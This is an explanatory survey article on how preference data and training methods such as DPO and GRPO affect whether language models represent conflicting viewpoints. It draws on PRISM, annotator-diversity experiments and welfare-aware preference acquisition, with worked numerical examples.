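# Which kinds of preference data help language models represent conflicting viewpoints

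## What pluralistic behaviour is and how preference data shape it

Preference data record which of a language model's responses people prefer. Developers collect them after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and use them to turn the model into an assistant whose answers people approve of. This works well where people mostly agree. But people disagree about religion, politics and how to comfort someone in mourning, and standard training still produces one model that leans towards one kind of answer. Research on pluralistic alignment tries to build models that can represent such disagreement. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) observes that most earlier alignment work assumed one set of values for everyone, and finds that current instruction tuning makes models' answers less varied.

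### Three forms of pluralism

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In this example, with invented percentages, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep access as it is.

Overton pluralism calls for a single answer that sets out all three positions. (The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.) Steerable pluralism calls for the model to follow a stated perspective. If a user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should argue coherently from that priority, even if it would have written something else by default. Distributional pluralism can be seen only over many answers. Across a thousand separate conversations,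 the model should back broad expansion in about 500, exemptions in about 300 and the status quo in about 200.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced this distinction in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* and defined each form. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The Overton window is the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers that whole set and nothing outside it. A steerably pluralistic model takes a question and an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and gives a response consistent with that attribute. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a reference population is.

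Each of these goals has a weakness. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly drawn window leads to false balance, in which a fringe view gets as much attention as a common one. Steering by broad attributes invites stereotypes. Matching a population means repeating its common errors as often as its members make them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold but should not assert it in half of its answers. Distributional pluralism therefore suits simulated surveys and studies of public opinion better than factual questions.

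The goals can also conflict. A model that lists all three positions on car-free streets every time never argues for just one, so its answers cannot match the 50/30/20 split. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy every definition at once. Describing an experimental result as "more pluralistic" is therefore incomplete unless the form of pluralism is clear.

### Whose views are the reference

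Wu and Bodhwani add that a claim must also specify whose views count. The model that matches the city's 50/30/20 split may poorly match the views of its cyclists or shopkeepers. They distinguish three kinds of human reference: an undivided aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by social or demographic attributes. They treat individual personalisation as a related but separate problem, since predicting what one user wants does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

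Their survey runs to 14 October 2026 and gathers 70 works. Only 29 state both a form of pluralism and an observed human reference clearly enough to enter their grid. Some of those works pursue more than one target, which gives 38 entries:

| Form of pluralism | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
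| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

No second coder checked these assignments, and the inclusion rules are strict, so the zeros do not prove that nobody has tried. The imbalance is still large: there is little evidence about Overton pluralism, and Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work on whether an answer covers the views held by people in a particular country or group.

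### What one preference record contains

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Their dataset includes more information about each judgement than most datasets do. One record from the start of a conversation has four parts.

- The prompt. Participants typed whatever they liked, though the researchers asked them to hold some conversations about their values and some about matters that people in their community dispute.
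- The candidate set, here up to four responses from different models. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings.
- The judgement. For each response the participant moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The dataset stores its position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants never saw.
- The judge. A pseudonymous identifier links each score to a survey in which the participant gave their age, religion, education and country, among other things, and described their values in their own words.

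Standard training needs much less. Rafailov and colleagues use only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The full record can easily be reduced to this preference pair, but it cannot be recovered from it. Suppose one participant scores two responses 90 and 20, while another scores them 61 and 60. Both records reduce to the same pair, although the first participant has a strong preference and the second barely has one. Kirk and colleagues chose scores partly because ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that sliders demand more thought, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may be another's 50.

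Datasets also usually omit who made each judgment. If five people compare the same two responses, a dataset may contain five anonymous pairs or a single pair recording the majority's choice. This omission matters much more for a prompt about abortion than for one about the capital of France.

### From records to a trained model

The simplest use of the data is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses, such as the ones that annotators preferred. Most other methods rest on a formula for how people choose between two responses, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a a score r(a), its reward, and assumes that

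$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. A developer trains a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the dataset's choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write high-scoring responses. The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and a reference model, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so a large β keeps the new model close to the reference model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of this training introduced by *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model writes several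 responses to one prompt. Each response is credited with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this comparison within the group replaces the separate value network of older methods, which saves memory.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution of the penalised objective, in which the best model π* multiplies the reference model's probability of each response y to a prompt x by an exponential of its reward:

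$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Solving this for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so that term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself. Write h(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

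$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y^{+}) - h(y^{-})]\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. In words, the loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected response does. Each training step raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one, and the step is larger where the model currently ranks the two the wrong way round.

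### Why a single reward turns disagreement into noise

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. Bradley–Terry fits this with a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Two different towns could produce these data. In one, every resident is torn and would pick A six times out of ten. In the other, 60% of residents would always pick A and 40% would always pick B. The fitted gap is the same for both, so the reward model can't distinguish them. The formula has one score per response and no term for the annotator, so it treats any departure from the common ranking as random error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the underlying assumption as being that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting judgements are noisy readings of one truth.

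*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences among differing annotators, and that recovering it requires rankings of three or more responses. A better formula alone would therefore not solve the problem, because pairwise data lack the information about who disagrees with whom.

Training can then magnify the majority's lead. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the formula for π* makes the odds of A over B equal to 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the tuned model writes A 60% of the time, which happens to match the share of annotators who prefer A. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model writes A 98% of the time. DPO has the same ideal solution, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid this effect. The effect harms distributional pluralism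 most directly.

With more than two responses, the single reward acts as a voting rule. Using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score.

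In the car-free streets example, suppose that residents who want a broad expansion and those who want no change all rank exemptions second, and that residents who prefer exemptions split evenly on their second choice. Exemptions then tie with broad expansion at 50% and beat the status quo with 80%, for an average of 65%. Broad expansion beats the status quo with 65%, for an average of 57.5%. Exemptions, the compromise, therefore earn the highest reward, although only 30% of residents rank them first and 50% rank broad expansion first.

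Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. When a system must take one action, there are good reasons to choose one that few people strongly reject. The same tendency may help Overton pluralism somewhat if annotators from every camp find a survey of the positions acceptable, though Sorensen and colleagues warn that people also tend to favour assertive answers. But favouring what few people strongly reject is plainly the wrong rule for reproducing the spread of opinion.

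Many developers first simplify the data further by taking a majority vote on each comparison, which gives a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split the same label. Halpern and colleagues point out that this also changes the voting rule, so that the reward ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A soft label, which records the share of annotators who preferred each response, preserves the size of the split but not which annotators were on each side.

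### How researchers measure pluralistic behaviour

To measure Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani compare the viewpoints that people support with those in the model's answer. Coverage is the share of supported viewpoints that the answer includes. Validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that people support. If residents hold five distinct views and an answer presents four, three of which match, coverage is 3/5 and validity is 3/4. Both measures are needed because a model can raise its coverage by listing more positions, including ones that nobody holds. Someone must also decide when two differently worded passages express the same view, so that paraphrases are not counted twice.

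Benchmarks often measure coverage less directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 questions, 45 of them from PRISM, that groups the people who answered each question into clusters by opinion. A judge model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a response would represent each person. The benchmark averages those scores within each cluster, so a large cluster does not outweigh a small one at that stage. This rewards responses that would represent people in many clusters. However, the benchmark does not separately check validity, and it relies on a model's prediction of what a person would feel.

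Distributional pluralism needs a distance between two sets of percentages. Total variation (TV) distance adds up the gaps between the human share P(y) and the model's share Q(y) for every answer y, and halves the sum:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

It equals the amount of probability that would have to move for the two to agree. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

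$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and the two figures are not comparable.

The choice between TV distance and JS divergence can change how two models compare. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model that splits 70/30/0. The TV distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives an answer that 10% of the group chose. A model that splits 60/30/10 has the same TV distance but gives all three answers. JS divergence, with logarithms to base 2, is 0.057 for the first model and 0.010 for the second. An average over many questions can still hide missing minority answers, so a careful study separately reports which answers the model never gives.

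Both measures also depend on how a researcher obtains the model's percentages. A researcher can use the probabilities of the option letters, tally many sampled answers, or ask the model to estimate the percentages, and these are different quantities. The human percentages are also uncertain, especially for small groups, where a few respondents can shift them noticeably.

To test steering, researchers can check whether a request to answer as group g brings the model closer to what members of g really answer. With D for a distance such as TV, Wu and Bodhwani measure the improvement as

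$$\Delta = D(\text{unsteered model}, \text{group}) - D(\text{steered model}, \text{group}),$$

where each distance compares the model's distribution of answers with the group's own. A positive value means movement towards the group. Say that 80% of the group favours a policy and the unsteered model favours it in 50% of its answers, a TV distance of 0.3. If steering pushes the model to 100%, the distance drops to 0.2 and Δ is +0.1. By this measure steering has helped, though the model has swapped a bland answer for a caricature with no dissenters. It makes sense, then, to report the remaining distance next to the improvement, and to include questions on which the groups hardly differ and steering should change little.

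### When the total is right and both groups are wrong

The choice of reference population can reverse a conclusion, as an example adapted from Wu and Bodhwani shows. The original has two unnamed groups of equal size. Here the groups are drivers and non-drivers, and the question is again whether to expand car-free streets.

| | Humans in favour | Model in favour | TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-drivers | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
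| Drivers | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Whole population | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model assigns each group the other group's views. Because the groups are equally large, the errors cancel, and a comparison using only the whole population would show a perfect match. If the model without steering is in favour half the time, its TV distance from each group is 0.3. Steering doubles that to 0.6, so Δ is −0.3 for both drivers and non-drivers. The model therefore passes a test of distributional pluralism for the city as a whole but fails a test of steerable pluralism for both groups. These numbers are invented, but errors can cancel in this way in any average over groups.

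### Which parts of the data can change

A developer who wants a more pluralistic model can change the preference data before changing the training method. One option is to recruit annotators from different countries and backgrounds. A less obvious one is to change the candidate responses that annotators choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that speaks to their faith, and others a secular one. If the model that generates the candidates almost never produces the religious reply, annotators can't choose it, and the dataset won't record that preference however varied the annotators are.

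The developer also decides whether to record votes as one majority label or as a soft label, and whether to keep an identifier that links each person's judgements. Judgements can also come from opinion surveys instead of comparisons of model responses. These surveys already record what large, carefully sampled populations think, and researchers can turn the answers into preference pairs. Developers can also change the example responses, either by using single responses that set out several viewpoints or by keeping many people's different answers to the same question, in the proportions in which people gave them.

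## Recruiting varied annotators and keeping their disagreements

The mix of annotators affects which replies a reward model favours. Suppose the grieving user might want either a religious or a secular reply, and that 80% of secular annotators prefer the secular reply while 80% of religious annotators prefer the religious one. If nine in ten annotators are secular, 74% of the recorded choices favour the secular reply. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores the secular reply about 1.05 higher, and it applies that gap to every user, religious or not.

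With equal numbers of religious and secular annotators, the votes would split evenly and the gap would be zero. Training would then keep the two replies in the same proportion as the reference model. So a balanced pool removes the tilt towards one group, but it does not teach the model to offer both replies or to work out which reply a given user wants.

### Who judged the early models

The annotator pools in early alignment work were often small, and some came from a single country. Kirk and colleagues compare the participants in PRISM with those in several well-known studies, including 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, and Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind.

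| | Bai | Ouyang | Glaese | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave demographic details | 28 | 19 | 533 | 1,500 |
| Living in the US | 100% | 17% | 0% | 26% |
| Living in the UK | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23% |
| White | 68% | 32% | 81% | 65% |
| Aged 55 or over | 0% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| No university degree | 18% | 11% | 0% | 41% |

The 28 people in the first column supplied more than 80% of the feedback in their study. Ouyang and colleagues had 40 annotators. Of the 19 who answered the demographic questions, over two-fifths lived in the Philippines or Bangladesh. Pools like these are a poor basis for deciding how a model should discuss religion or old age, though they may be adequate for judging whether a summary is accurate.

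Developers can also narrow an annotator pool after recruiting it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists decisions they face, such as whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers and whether to check annotations against the designers' own. These checks catch careless work on factual tasks, but on contested questions they can also lead developers to exclude people for disagreeing with the designers. The paper finds that technical reports often justify such choices only partly, or not at all.

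### PRISM's participants

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback, covering how researchers collect it and from whom. PRISM, released a year later, was to its creators' knowledge the first dataset to link people's ratings of model responses to their detailed survey answers.

Kirk and colleagues recruited all 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. All the participants completed the survey, and 1,396 went on to talk to the models. The US and UK samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, because otherwise the countries with the most active Prolific users would have dominated the sample.

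PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but nearly half live in the US or the UK. Most (59%) have a university degree, and half are under 35. Only 60 were born in Asia, and 31 are Muslim. Of the 50 born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel. Participants had to be fluent in English, and about 99% of the text is in English. The pool is still much broader than earlier ones, but PRISM's results for "Asia" or "the Middle East" each rest on a few dozen English-speaking crowdworkers.

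The survey's participants also disagreed about how much it matters that a model reflects their values. They rated its importance at 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26 and answers spread across the scale in almost a bell curve. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores of 86 to 89.

### How the choice of judges changes the winner

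Differences in what people talk to models about explain only a small part of the preference differences between groups in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues grouped opening prompts into small neighbourhoods of similar text, and 84% of these neighbourhoods were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. In one, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists. People still differed in their preferences when the prompt was the same.

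The ranking of models also depends on who votes. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 falls four places among participants in the US, Llama 7B falls seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B climbs seven in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, because random samples of 100 participants are enough to scramble the order of the top ten models, and PRISM's regional groups are often about that size or smaller.

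Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing a model for everybody. They drew a group of participants, selected the model with the group's highest average rating, and measured how much other participants liked that model. Some groups were 10 to 100 people drawn at random from the representative US or UK sample. Others contained 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 or over.

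Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. In the US, all-male groups made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size. The choices of all-White groups raised the average rating across the whole US sample but left non-White participants worse off, so a developer who looked only at that average would conclude that recruiting White annotators alone was an improvement.

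No choice of model satisfied most people. The most popular model in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models they were shown, usually four. This is evidence against relying on any single model, however representative the group that picks it. But the simulation only covered choices between finished models, so it can't show how much a different pool of participants would change a model during training.

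### What 1,095 raters disagreed about

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They took prompts about gender from existing safety and bias benchmarks and had an "uncensored" version of Wizard-Vicuna-7B answer them. To vary the answers, they sometimes told the model to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on equality. They selected 1,761 prompt-response pairs and translated them into German.

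The raters were 1,095 people from the US and Germany, again recruited through Prolific. Each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". That gives 5,475 ratings per dimension and 27,375 in all, with about three raters per response. The sample leans young and liberal: 73% were 40 or younger, and 54% were liberal or fairly liberal, against 19% on the conservative side. In *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, an earlier workshop paper about a dataset of the same size and design, Ali, Kocak and colleagues list demographic imbalance among the main difficulties in collecting such data.

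Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, though this includes differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree" on the five-point scale. Of the responses rated emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic.

To test whether demographic groups rated differently, Ali and colleagues fitted a regression for each dimension that included raters' country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and allowed for some people rating more harshly than others. Seven of the 70 demographic coefficients were statistically significant, all with p-values of 0.01 or below. Chance alone would produce fewer than one at that level, on average.

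| Raters | Compared with | More or less likely to call a response | Odds ratio | If 50% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black | White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black | White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
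| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

The last column matters because the paper's wording makes the differences sound larger than they are. The abstract's statement that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did is based on an odds ratio of 0.82. At that ratio, if half of women would agree that a response is toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. The difference is real, but men's and women's ratings still largely overlap. Politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, and country made none on any dimension.

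Other studies find even weaker effects. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 raters, mostly in the US and the UK, on how best to act in a range of scenarios. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose the action that expressed a given trait at similar rates. This does not flatly contradict Ali and colleagues, since four of their seven effects involve politics or ethnicity rather than nationality, age or gender. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) used four datasets and three models to examine how often language models agree with individual human annotators. The best predictor of agreement was how much people disagreed about the item, and the annotator's demographic group mattered much less.

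Researchers may also mistake individual differences for demographic ones. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that several studies found better predictions after adding demographic details, but didn't check whether an annotator ID alone would have worked as well. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a Llama model fine-tuned on annotators' demographic profiles. It beat models given only the text, but not because of the demographic information. Recruiting across demographic groups is still worthwhile because it brings in people whom a convenience sample would miss, but it captures only part of the disagreement.

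### From single ratings to preference pairs

Ali and colleagues used the ratings to fine-tune seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Six are labelled "uncensored" and the seventh "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed its tendency to refuse, so all seven had plenty of room to become less toxic. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent. It agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. The researchers averaged the results over the seven models with a meta-analysis that allowed the true effect to differ between them.

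DPO needs preference pairs, but the raters had scored responses one at a time. According to the supplement, the preferred response in each pair is the one participants rated higher on the relevant dimension. Ali and colleagues do not specify which responses they paired. Since each person rated only five responses out of 1,761, few people can have rated two answers to the same prompt. Many pairs therefore probably compare ratings from different people.

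Pairing responses rated by different people would add errors. Suppose response A is slightly more toxic than response B. A lenient rater sees A and disagrees that it is toxic, while a strict rater sees B and chooses "neutral". The pair then marks A as better, although either rater would have preferred B after seeing both. Keeping more ratings per response would reduce such errors, and this could affect the results of the experiments on disagreement.

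### Training on one group's judgements

In the first experiment, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings on each side. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, or 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Each of these two differences amounts to about five more answers in a hundred that the judge considers emotionally aware. All three differences are statistically significant.

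Conservative and Black raters had been more likely to call responses emotionally aware, yet training on their ratings produced lower scores. The groups may have ranked the responses differently. They may also have rated different responses, since the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings on each dimension, too few to cover all 1,761. More generous ratings alone can't explain the lower scores, because DPO learns from differences between responses, and adding one point to every rating in a group would not change any preference pair.

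Another possibility is that the judge's standard differs from the raters'. GPT-4o-mini applied the same definition of emotional awareness to every model. A model trained on conservatives' ratings might have moved closer to what conservatives consider emotionally aware and further from the judge's definition. Testing this would require conservatives to rate both models' answers, which the study did not do.

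Raters within each group also disagreed considerably. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model trained on women's preferences as a single set therefore still learns an average over women who disagree with each other.

### Finer scales and more ratings

In the second and third experiments, Ali and colleagues changed how they recorded the same toxicity judgements. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to the model before fine-tuning, so a more negative number means less toxic answers.

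| How the ratings were recorded | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale without neutral answers | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each response | −0.158 |
| One randomly chosen rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

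The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than the two-point scale did, a statistically significant difference. However, Ali and colleagues collected all the answers on the five-point scale and converted them to the coarser ones, dropping neutral answers for the two-point version. A coarser scale also creates more ties. "Disagree" and "strongly disagree" can form a preference pair on the five-point scale but not on the two-point one. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having more pairs to train on, rather than from the finer scale's extra detail about each judgement.

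Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives, but their results suggest a simpler explanation.

If raters disagree about roughly 85% of responses, keeping only the unanimous ones leaves about 260 of the 1,761, compared with 5,475 separate ratings in the full set. A model trained on so little data would be expected to change less, regardless of how useful the disagreements are. Taking the majority vote also shrinks the data, to one label per response.

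The number of labels is not the whole explanation, because averaging leaves just as few labels and still achieves −0.229, which is statistically indistinguishable from keeping them all. Averaging also removes disagreement. If one rater strongly agrees that a response is toxic and another strongly disagrees, their average is "neutral", the same as if both were unsure. If preserving disagreement were what helped the model, averaging should have done much worse.

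Averaging helps in a different way, by reducing the noise in each label. Majority voting does this badly with three raters and five options. If three people answer "strongly disagree", "disagree" and "agree", no answer has a majority, so Ali and colleagues pick one of the three at random. The average is "disagree", a sensible compromise. When a response has only two raters, every disagreement is settled at random. These random picks would explain why majority voting did barely better than choosing one rater's answer at random. The experiment gives good reason to avoid majority votes when a handful of raters use a fine scale, but it does not show that the model learned anything about minority views.

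Even when the dataset keeps every rating, DPO fits one set of probabilities to all the pairs. Contradictory pairs therefore act much like a soft label, and the model does not reproduce the way people disagree.

### DPO against GRPO

In their last experiment, Ali and colleagues combined the toxicity and emotional awareness data and compared two training methods. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. For GRPO, the researchers converted ratings into rewards. On toxicity, "strongly disagree" earned 1, "disagree" 0.8, "neutral" 0.5, "agree" 0.2 and "strongly agree" 0.

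This is weak evidence against GRPO in general. Every new response the model writes during GRPO training needs a reward. Ali and colleagues explain how to convert a human rating into a reward, but not where the rating comes from when no human has seen the response. A well-trained reward model might have given quite different results.

The comparison between single-purpose DPO models is more informative. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but it also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness ratings did (0.083). Training on emotional awareness ratings also reduced toxicity by about 0.146. The starting models readily wrote abusive answers about women, and these effects may overlap simply because both kinds of training made the models stop.

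### Why a less toxic model need not be more pluralistic

A model that answered every question about gender roles with the same courteous, progressive opinion would do well on both of Ali and colleagues' measures. But it would leave out common views, never vary its answers and perhaps ignore a request to argue from a conservative position. The researchers generated every test answer at temperature zero, which makes a model give its single most likely answer, so their evaluation could not detect distributional pluralism.

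The study therefore supports the narrower claim that who rates the data, and how researchers record the ratings, can change a model's behaviour. The choice of raters had a small effect. The responses all came from one 7-billion-parameter model and all concerned gender, which limited what a model could learn from any group's ratings, although the persona instructions added some variety. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem.

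Few recent experiments vary the annotator pool and nothing else. In a related design, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained six models to predict which policy proposals participants would choose, using the programmes of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro as a benchmark. Liberals outnumbered conservatives in the sample, so the researchers retrained the models on balanced subsets. All six models still predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists. Gender differences varied by model, with three predicting women's choices better and two predicting men's better. Equal numbers in the training data evidently don't guarantee equal accuracy, perhaps because some groups' choices are harder to predict or because models learn more about some people than others during pretraining.

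*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes OpinionGPT as one base model with eleven adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Each adapter learned only from text that one demographic group produced, such as Germans, older people or conservatives. Because the content of the training text differs along with the group, comparing the adapters cannot isolate the effect of who judges.

A cleaner test would have several groups rate the same responses in equal numbers, train one model per group in the same way, and then let members of every group judge every model. Ali and colleagues' first experiment comes closest, but it lacks the final step.

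### Sharing a limited budget

A proportional sample is an expensive way to measure a small group's preferences precisely. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 annotators and one-eighth of the population belongs to a minority. A proportional sample contains 125 members of the minority, and the estimated share of them who prefer a response has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the majority. Recruiting 500 people from each group brings both margins to about 4 points, and the developer can still weight the groups by their true size when it needs an overall figure.

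Developers increasingly let a language model guess what a person with a given profile would prefer, because this costs much less than asking people. The guesses are better for some people than for others, so Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, ask which guesses are most worth replacing with real answers.

Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), assigns each person i a utility U between 0 and 1, which measures how accurate the training labels are for that person. It equals one minus the average squared error of the labels, and a label obtained by asking the person counts as having no error. The method then chooses questions to maximise a weighted total of these utilities. Asking person i about comparison j has a value of approximately

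$$s_{ij} \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1},$$

leaving out a factor that is the same for everyone.

- The first term, s, estimates how wrong the current guess is. The true answer is not yet known, so Ding and colleagues use the average prediction of three stronger models in its place. If the base model gives a 0.8 chance that someone prefers the first response and the stronger models agree, the expected squared error is 0.16. If they put the chance at 0.4, it is 0.40, and the question becomes more valuable.
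- The weight w is larger for members of a group that the developer wants to prioritise. A parameter called γ sets how much larger: at γ = 2, it doubles.
- The last term favours people whose preferences the labels currently represent badly. At ρ = 1 it has no effect, and the more negative ρ is, the stronger it becomes. At ρ = −5, a person with a utility of 0.77 gets about 26% more priority than one with 0.82.

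WAPA picks the most valuable question, updates that person's utility and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best set of questions for the estimated objective. They also prove that maximising the plain average can leave a group's minimum requirements unmet even when the budget could meet everyone's, a problem that suitable weights solve.

The main test of the method used Roleplay, a collection of fictional user profiles with artificially generated preferences. The budget covered 20% of the comparisons, and the priority group was a random tenth of the profiles. The baselines were random selection, two rules that select comparisons with uncertain or disputed predictions (entropy and reference disagreement), and two existing active learning methods, APL and BAL-PM, which are designed to select informative comparisons regardless of who benefits.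 For the African profiles, average utility in percent was as follows.

| Method | Everyone | Worst-served 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| APL | 82.9 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Entropy | 86.8 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| BAL-PM | 87.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Reference disagreement | 87.4 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| WAPA, everyone weighted equally | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
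| WAPA, γ = 2 and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The results for Asia, North America and Europe look similar. Much of WAPA's advantage comes from finding the wrong guesses, since it leads even when it treats everyone equally. The priorities then determine who benefits. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1, the priority group gained 9 to 10 percentage points, but it took more than a third of the budget, and both the average and the worst-served tenth did worse. Setting ρ to −5 moderates this, because each answer from the priority group raises its members' utilities and makes the next question to them less valuable. The combination in the last row still gives the priority group a gain of about 4 points and lowers the average by at most 0.2 points.

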